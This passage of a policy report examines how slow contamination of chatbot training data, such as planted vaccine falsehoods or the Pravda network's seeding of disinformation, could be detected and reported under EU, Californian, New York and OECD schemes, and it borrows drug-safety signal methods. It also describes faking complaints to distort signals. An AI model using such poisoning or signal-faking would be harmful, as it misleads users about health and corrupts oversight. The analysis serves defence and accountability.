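A company can change a model without changing its name. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The cause may be new training data, but it may equally be new safety training or a cheaper way of running the model. Kaplan's results for one unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, six times the half-point rise in the first example.

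Chauvin and colleagues developed an inexpensive way to detect when an online model has changed. They send the model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Any change to the model's weights tends to shift these probabilities slightly. They checked 189 online model services every hour for more than four months, and the provider with the most changes averaged 2.2 per service per year. Hourly checks of one model would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 to $332 for two other methods. However, only 23 percent of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, disclose the probabilities. The method also cannot distinguish a new training run from new hardware. Its main use here is to date changes. If answers on a subject get worse while the probabilities stay the same, the cause is probably something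 other than a change in the weights.

One such cause is the system prompt, the instructions that a company places before every conversation. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on the social network X ran with altered instructions. Two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a faulty update. An altered prompt can slant a model's answers as thoroughly as contaminated training data can, and within minutes. Testers can check whether the slant remains when the model runs without the company's prompt, but many chatbots do not allow this.

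The measured error rate can also change because users ask different questions. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists shifts in users and their prompts among the possible causes of drift, along with changes to search, tools and safety rules. Suppose a model gets 3 percent of general health questions wrong and 10 percent of questions about rare drugs. If rare drugs go from a tenth to a fifth of all questions, the overall error rate rises from 3.7 to 4.4 percent even though the model hasn't changed. A fixed panel of questions avoids this problem, but a screen of live traffic has to adjust for the changing mix.

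Comparing similar subjects can rule out some of these explanations. If errors about one vaccine rise while errors about similar vaccines do not, a general decline in the model is an unlikely cause. The comparison is less useful if the developer has changed how the model handles that particular vaccine, which is quite possible if the vaccine is already in the news.

Finally, the correct answer may have changed. When a health authority lowers a recommended dose, a model that learned the old one becomes wrong without any contamination. If the testers forget to update their list of answers, they will count a newer model's correct reply as an error and mistake an improvement for a decline. They can avoid most of this by asking only about settled facts, such as the atomic number of gold. But that leaves out topics such as new drugs and recent wars, where the right answer is most likely to change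 between tests.

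## Reporting harm that has no date

A tester who finds that a model's answers have got worse still has to report it to someone who can act on it. Users seldom report the problem, because a person who believes a false answer doesn't know anything is wrong. Doctors and fact-checkers may notice a pattern, and researchers who ask every release of the model the same questions may be able to measure it. The developer has the best evidence and is usually the only one with a legal duty to report.

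Most reporting schemes deal with events. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents as events that caused or could have caused harm to people, property or the environment. An event has a date, and usually a known victim or a sequence of steps that led to it, but gradual contamination may have none of these when someone discovers it.

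An invented case shows how the main reporting schemes would deal with harm that has no date. A chatbot answers 2 percent of questions about childhood vaccines wrongly. Three later releases over 18 months raise that to 2.3, 2.6 and 3 percent, because a false claim about the measles vaccine has become more common in the training data. Parents ask a million such questions a month, so the latest version gives about 10,000 more wrong answers a month than the original. Some parents put off a vaccination, and one unvaccinated child goes to hospital with measles.

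### The vaccine case under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, and a separate duty requires the same of providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Under both duties, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

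The child's illness could meet this definition. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts a condition that requires hospital treatment as serious harm. It gives "significant drops in accuracy" as an example of an incident or malfunction. The harm can also be indirect, as when an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor then makes the wrong diagnosis. One percentage point may not be a significant drop, but under the draft a system also malfunctions if it falls short of the performance stated in its technical documentation. That criterion would apply here only if the documentation gave a performance figure for vaccine questions.

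The causal link is harder to establish. Under the draft guidance, a malfunction caused the harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. If the malfunction is the wrong answer itself, it is enough to show that the parent relied on that answer, and nobody has to prove that contamination produced it. But someone would have to connect a hospital admission with a conversation that took place months earlier.

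If the malfunction is the decline in accuracy, the link is weaker still. Two of every three wrong answers from the latest version would have been wrong anyway. With an error rate of r₀ before the decline and r₁ after it, the chance that the decline caused a particular wrong answer is:

(r₁ − r₀) / r₁ = (3 − 2) / 3 = 1/3

The formula assumes that the decline added wrong answers without correcting any old ones. The probability it gives is more than a half only if the error rate has more than doubled. A smaller decline would fail a "more probable than not" test in every individual case, even if it had certainly harmed somebody. The draft also uses the looser phrase "reasonably likely", which a one-in-three chance might satisfy.

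Harm that has no date can still be reportable, because the deadline runs from discovery. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident once it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or 10 days for a death. But a provider can avoid triggering the deadline by not testing its vaccine answers, since it may then never become aware of the problem.

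Article 73 would not apply to this chatbot in any case, because it covers only high-risk systems, and a general chatbot does not become high-risk just because parents ask it about vaccines. The article's reporting duty began to apply in August 2026, but it has little to apply to until the rules that determine which systems are high-risk take effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those rules to December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

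If the company sold the model as a medical device, Article 73 would cover only infringements of fundamental rights, and harm to health would fall under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. That regulation fits the case better. It counts a deterioration in a device's performance as an incident, and its Article 88 requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in incidents that are not individually serious, if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk. However, this duty to report trends applies only to products that their makers intend for medical use.

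### General-purpose models

The duty on general-purpose models is more relevant to a chatbot. It has applied since August 2025 to models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Companies can follow the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) to show that they comply.

The code makes some allowance for slow harm. Companies that sign it must give the start and end dates of a serious incident, "or best approximations thereof". They must report serious harm to health within 15 days of learning that their model was involved, or of suspecting it with reasonable likelihood. They can provide the root cause analysis in a later report. They also agree to look for incidents in research papers, social media and incident databases, and to tell users and other outsiders how to report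 them.

The code still requires companies to report only serious incidents. A company that knew its error rate had risen, but knew of no victim, would not have to report anything under this commitment. The code mentions near misses and patterns found through monitoring only as information to include in a report about a serious incident. The vaccine case therefore becomes reportable only if someone traces the child's illness to the chatbot.

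Describing a government too favourably would be even less likely to qualify as a serious incident. The draft guidance on Article 73 lists the functioning of democratic institutions among the collective interests that an infringement can harm, but the infringement must also be a serious incident. A slanted answer causes no injury or damage to property, and it would be hard to show that it broke a law protecting fundamental rights.

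### California, New York and the OECD

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a much higher threshold. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which cover harm from a catastrophic risk, some cases in which a model deceives its developer, and injury or death caused by loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights. A California State Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law also counts serious injuries, but the harm must come from a single incident and from particular kinds of conduct, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight.

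Wrong answers about vaccines are not on that list. They might contribute to more than 50 serious illnesses over several years, but no single incident would have caused those illnesses. The law also excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI model, and much of what a model learns from false web pages fits that description. The law does cover unauthorised modification of the weights if it injures someone, but data poisoning seems unlikely to count, because the developer chooses the data and runs the training.

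New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to match California's law more closely, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so the vaccine case is likely to fail for the same reasons. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the deadline as 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Members of the public can report under both laws, but only about critical safety incidents. IRMI notes that a report in New York must include the date of the incident. The vaccine case has no such date, only four release dates and a gradual rise between them.

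The definitions used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) fit much better. The OECD defines an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm. Any injury to the health of a person or group counts as harm, and only a "serious" incident requires a serious injury. Harm to communities, which the EU's definition leaves out, also counts and might cover a political slant. The OECD uses the term hazard for a situation in which nobody has yet come to harm but an incident could plausibly follow, as techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms* sets out.

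Under these definitions, the vaccine case is a hazard as soon as someone measures the decline, and it becomes an incident if a child falls ill as a result. But the definitions are only recommendations, so nobody has to report the hazard or the incident.

| Scheme | Status in December 2026 | Where the vaccine case fails |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Reporting duty applies, but the rules on which systems are high-risk are postponed | The chatbot is not a high-risk system |
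| AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Nobody connects a victim with the model, so the deadline never starts |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Severity and type of harm |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Severity and type of harm |
| OECD definitions | Published, not binding | The case fits, but nobody has to report it |

### A duty that does not depend on an incident

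Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, may cover gradual contamination even when nobody has filed an incident report. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Act, the first time it had done so for an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). From January 2027 OpenAI must assess the service's systemic risks, including those to public health and elections, and take steps to reduce them. An independent auditor will check its compliance. A slow decline in the quality of ChatGPT's answers about vaccines could appear in such an assessment even if nobody had identified a victim.

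Vetted outside researchers also gain the right to request data to study these risks, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. AlgorithmWatch is already using the same right to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. A researcher could request data from OpenAI on how often people ask about vaccines. Outsiders need that number to estimate the harm, and they currently have to guess it.

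It is less clear whether the law covers answers the model gives from memory. The Commission designated ChatGPT because of its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but the chatbot does not search the web for every question. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function too, as a related system, and that the law should in any case allow scrutiny of training data. The Commission has not settled this. OpenAI also writes the assessment, so it may leave out a decline that the company has not measured.

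### Voluntary channels

The AI Incident Database, a public archive run by a non-profit, accepts reports from anyone. Its editors have filed the Pravda network as Incident 968 and grouped 27 reports under that number. The incident's title describes the network as "allegedly seeding" AI models with Kremlin disinformation. One of the reports is Meduza's *Russia flooding training data to influence chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude* (2025), which overstates what NewsGuard's audit showed about training data.

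The word "allegedly" is appropriate, and grouping the reports keeps one campaign from being counted 27 times. But the 27 reports reflect press attention rather than 27 separate findings of harm. The network was also easy to file because it had a name, a suspected operator and a published audit. The vaccine case has none of these and would probably produce no news reports.

In 2022 the database's editors proposed a separate category, called issues, for alleged harms that have not yet happened or that nobody has detected. They had a backlog of informative reports that did not describe an incident. The vaccine decline would fit this category before anyone found a victim. But people who count incidents to judge how much harm AI is doing will leave issues out.

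MITRE ATLAS, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, is a public catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems. It includes the poisoning of training data, and one of its case studies is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned abusive language from Twitter users in 2016. Microsoft shut Tay down within a day, so the case had a clear date and obvious symptoms. MITRE also lets organisations share incidents anonymously. This is a good place to report deliberate poisoning, but most contamination has no attacker, and someone who sees only a rise in wrong answers cannot tell whether an attacker caused it.

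Proposals for disclosing flaws come closer to what is needed, because a flaw can exist before it harms anyone. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed standard flaw reports for general-purpose models, legal protection for researchers who submit them in good faith, and a centre to send each report to every developer the flaw may affect. Such a centre would suit contamination particularly well, because several companies may have trained on the same false pages.

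At a hacking conference in August 2024, 495 people tried this approach by looking for flaws in an earlier Olmo model from the Allen Institute for AI. They could win a bounty by showing that the model did not behave as its documentation claimed, which often required a set of examples rather than a single bad answer. People could report a gradual decline in the same way, provided the developer had published a baseline figure.

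### How drug regulators find weak signals

Drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem since the 1960s, when they set up reporting systems in response to the birth defects caused by thalidomide. A doctor or patient who suspects that a medicine caused a reaction can report it without proving the link. Most single reports are weak evidence, because the patient might have fallen ill anyway. Regulators look for combinations of drug and reaction that appear more often than expected, then investigate them with better data.

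A reporting system can reveal harm with very few reports. By July 1999, the American system for reporting vaccine reactions had received 15 reports of bowel obstruction in infants given a new rotavirus vaccine. Health officials recommended suspending its use, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. Later studies estimated the risk at about one case per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

A common way to find such combinations is the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR:

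PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports about the drug that mention the reaction, and b is the number of other reports about the same drug. For all other drugs, c is the number of reports that mention the reaction, and d is the number that do not. Applied to chatbots, the drug becomes a model version and the reaction becomes a complaint about a particular subject:

| | Complaints about vaccine answers | Other complaints | Total |
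|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |
| All other models | 100 | 19,900 | 20,000 |

Vaccine answers account for 2 percent of complaints about the new version and 0.5 percent of complaints about the others, a ratio of 4, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2.8 to 5.8. This easily meets a widely used rule under which a combination counts as a signal if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a statistical test indicates that chance is an unlikely explanation.

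The ratio compares shares of complaints, so a ratio of 4 does not mean that the new version gives four times as many wrong answers about vaccines. The shares can change for other reasons. If a billing fault led to another 2,000 complaints about the new version, the ratio would fall from 4 to 2 even though the vaccine answers were the same. A news story about chatbots and vaccines could raise it.

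### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

The most important difference is that patients usually notice when they are ill, while people misled by a chatbot do not know they have been misled. The more convincing the false answer, the less likely they are to complain, so complaints will reveal obvious mistakes much better than subtle ones.

Researchers also know too little about who was exposed. When reports suggest that a drug may be harmful, researchers can use prescriptions and medical records to compare people who took it with people who did not. Chatbot companies know how many people use each version and could work out what they ask about, but they seldom publish usage figures by subject. Without those figures, researchers cannot rule out that complaints rose only because more parents were asking.

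The product also changes. Packets of the same medicine have the same ingredients and a batch number to identify them if something goes wrong, but two people using a chatbot with the same name may get different model weights, instructions or search results. Pooling their complaints could treat several products as one, while separating every version could leave too few complaints to analyse.

The comparison group may be contaminated too. If every company has trained on the same false text, vaccine complaints will rise for all the models together and the ratio will stay near 1. The method detects what is unusual about one model, so it is poorly suited to finding errors that models share.

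Finally, reports are easy to fake. Suppose the new version had only 10 genuine complaints about vaccines among its 2,000, which would give a ratio of 1. Thirty invented complaints would raise it to 3.9. A competitor could do this, or a group that wanted an accurate answer changed. Drug regulators receive misleading reports too, but a doctor's report comes from a professional and often has a medical record to support it, while most chatbot complaints would come from strangers.

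Drug regulators use other evidence besides reports. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, runs Sentinel, a system that searches insurance and hospital records for possible side effects. The nearest equivalent for chatbots is a standard set of questions put to every release. Complaints would be most useful for deciding which subjects to add to the set, and testers could then compare releases to see whether the answers had changed. This would also limit the damage from fake complaints, which could waste testers' time but could not create an error in the model.

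### What a useful report would contain

Existing forms provide a starting point. The OECD's common framework has 29 criteria for describing an incident, according to the abstract of OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025), and the EU code asks for approximate dates, the model involved and the chain of events. A report on gradual contamination also needs a measured change and a clear account of how uncertain its cause is. For the vaccine case it might look like this:

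| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | One dose of measles vaccine always gives lifelong protection, contrary to official advice to have two |
| Model versions | Four releases over 18 months, with the date of each test |
| Languages | English, Spanish and Polish, with a rise only in English |
| Baseline | First version: 80 wrong answers to 4,000 vaccine questions, or 2 percent |
| Effect | Latest version: 120 wrong out of 4,000, a rise of 1.0 point (95 percent interval 0.3 to 1.7) |
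| Retrieval | Off. With search on, the rise was 0.2 points, which chance could explain |
| Suspected source | A group of websites that use the same wording and first appeared in public crawls two years ago |
| Confidence in the cause | High that the answers got worse, moderate that training was responsible, low that these websites were |
| Known harm | None confirmed |

The last entry on confidence has three parts because each makes a claim that rests on different evidence. The interval supports the claim that the answers got worse, assuming the questions are independent. The test without search makes retrieval an unlikely cause, but doesn't show whether new training data or some other change to the model was responsible. Only the developer could confirm the role of the websites. A form with a single box for the cause would encourage people to claim too much or not to report at all.

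The report should include the questions and the full answers, because the company may retire the old versions before anyone reads the report. It should also list the number of other subjects the testers examined, so that readers can judge the risk of a false alarm.

### False alarms

If developers had to report every apparent decline, most reports could be wrong. In the earlier example, a test on 1,000 topics found 16 real declines and about 25 false ones. The draft guidance on Article 73 defends its narrow definition for this reason, arguing that a wider one would send authorities information about incidents they don't need to act on.

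That is a good argument against giving every small decline a 15-day deadline, but not against collecting the information. The developer could publish results from a fixed panel of questions with each release and file a separate report only if a repeat test confirmed a decline. Makers of medical devices already have to file similar trend reports. The testing would cost money. Companies might also choose questions on which their models do well, so an outside body should set at least part of the panel.

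Companies may also fear that a report will count as an admission of fault. The Commission has ruled this out for serious incidents involving general-purpose models, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A scheme for reporting weaker signals would need this assurance even more, since many of its reports would turn out to be mistaken.

### Publicity for people who plant text

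A public report can help the people behind a campaign by showing them which claims got through and which models repeated them. It also gives contractors evidence to show their clients, and it puts another copy of the false claim on the web, where a crawler may collect it. Text that rebuts a claim probably does less harm than text that asserts it, but an extractor or a model that rewrites pages could drop the rebuttal.

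Security researchers handle a similar problem by telling the software maker first and publishing later, often after 90 days. Contamination may take longer to fix, because removing what a model learned can require new training, but a company could quickly block or correct a specific answer in the meantime. Other developers would need the warning before it became public, since their training data may contain the same pages. A coordinating centre like the one Longpre and colleagues proposed could pass it on.

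Complete secrecy would be worse than some publicity, because outsiders could not check the findings and exaggerated claims about a campaign's success would go unanswered. A public version of the findings could state the subject, the size of the effect and the uncertainty without listing the websites or repeating the wording that worked. A finding that a large campaign had no measurable effect is also worth publishing, because it gives the campaign's sponsors a reason to stop paying.

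### Trade secrecy

Companies regard the contents of their training data as a trade secret, and current laws largely protect that. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public cannot use records requests to obtain incident reports filed under California's SB 53. The state will share the reports with legislators and the governor, but companies' trade secrets may be redacted. The first annual report on the incidents is due on 1 January 2027, and the law keeps trade secrets out of it (Counsel Stack). Researchers can combine many reports about drugs to look for weak signals, but these restrictions mean they could not do the same with the SB 53 reports.

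Another California law, AB 2013, has required companies to disclose more about their training data since January 2026. A description of the datasets may help an investigator rule out some sources, but it won't show whether a particular page passed the filters or how many copies of a false claim remained, which an investigator would need to know in the vaccine case.

A company could answer that question without publishing its corpus. A regulator could send it the false claim and the suspected websites, and the company could search its data and report how many matching documents each version's corpus contains. The regulator would have to trust the search or inspect it, but competitors would learn very little. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act gives the EU's AI Office some of the powers needed for this. For chatbots that a company builds on its own model, the office can demand access and explanations,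 and when checking compliance with the Act, it can order the company to keep relevant data.

Those powers may come too late for a slow decline. The Act forbids providers of high-risk systems to alter them in ways that could affect an investigation without first telling the authorities, and the draft guidance gives overwriting training datasets as an example. But that rule applies only after the provider has reported a serious incident. In the vaccine case, the company would have replaced the model three times before anyone had a reason to report, and it might no longer have the first version's training corpus.
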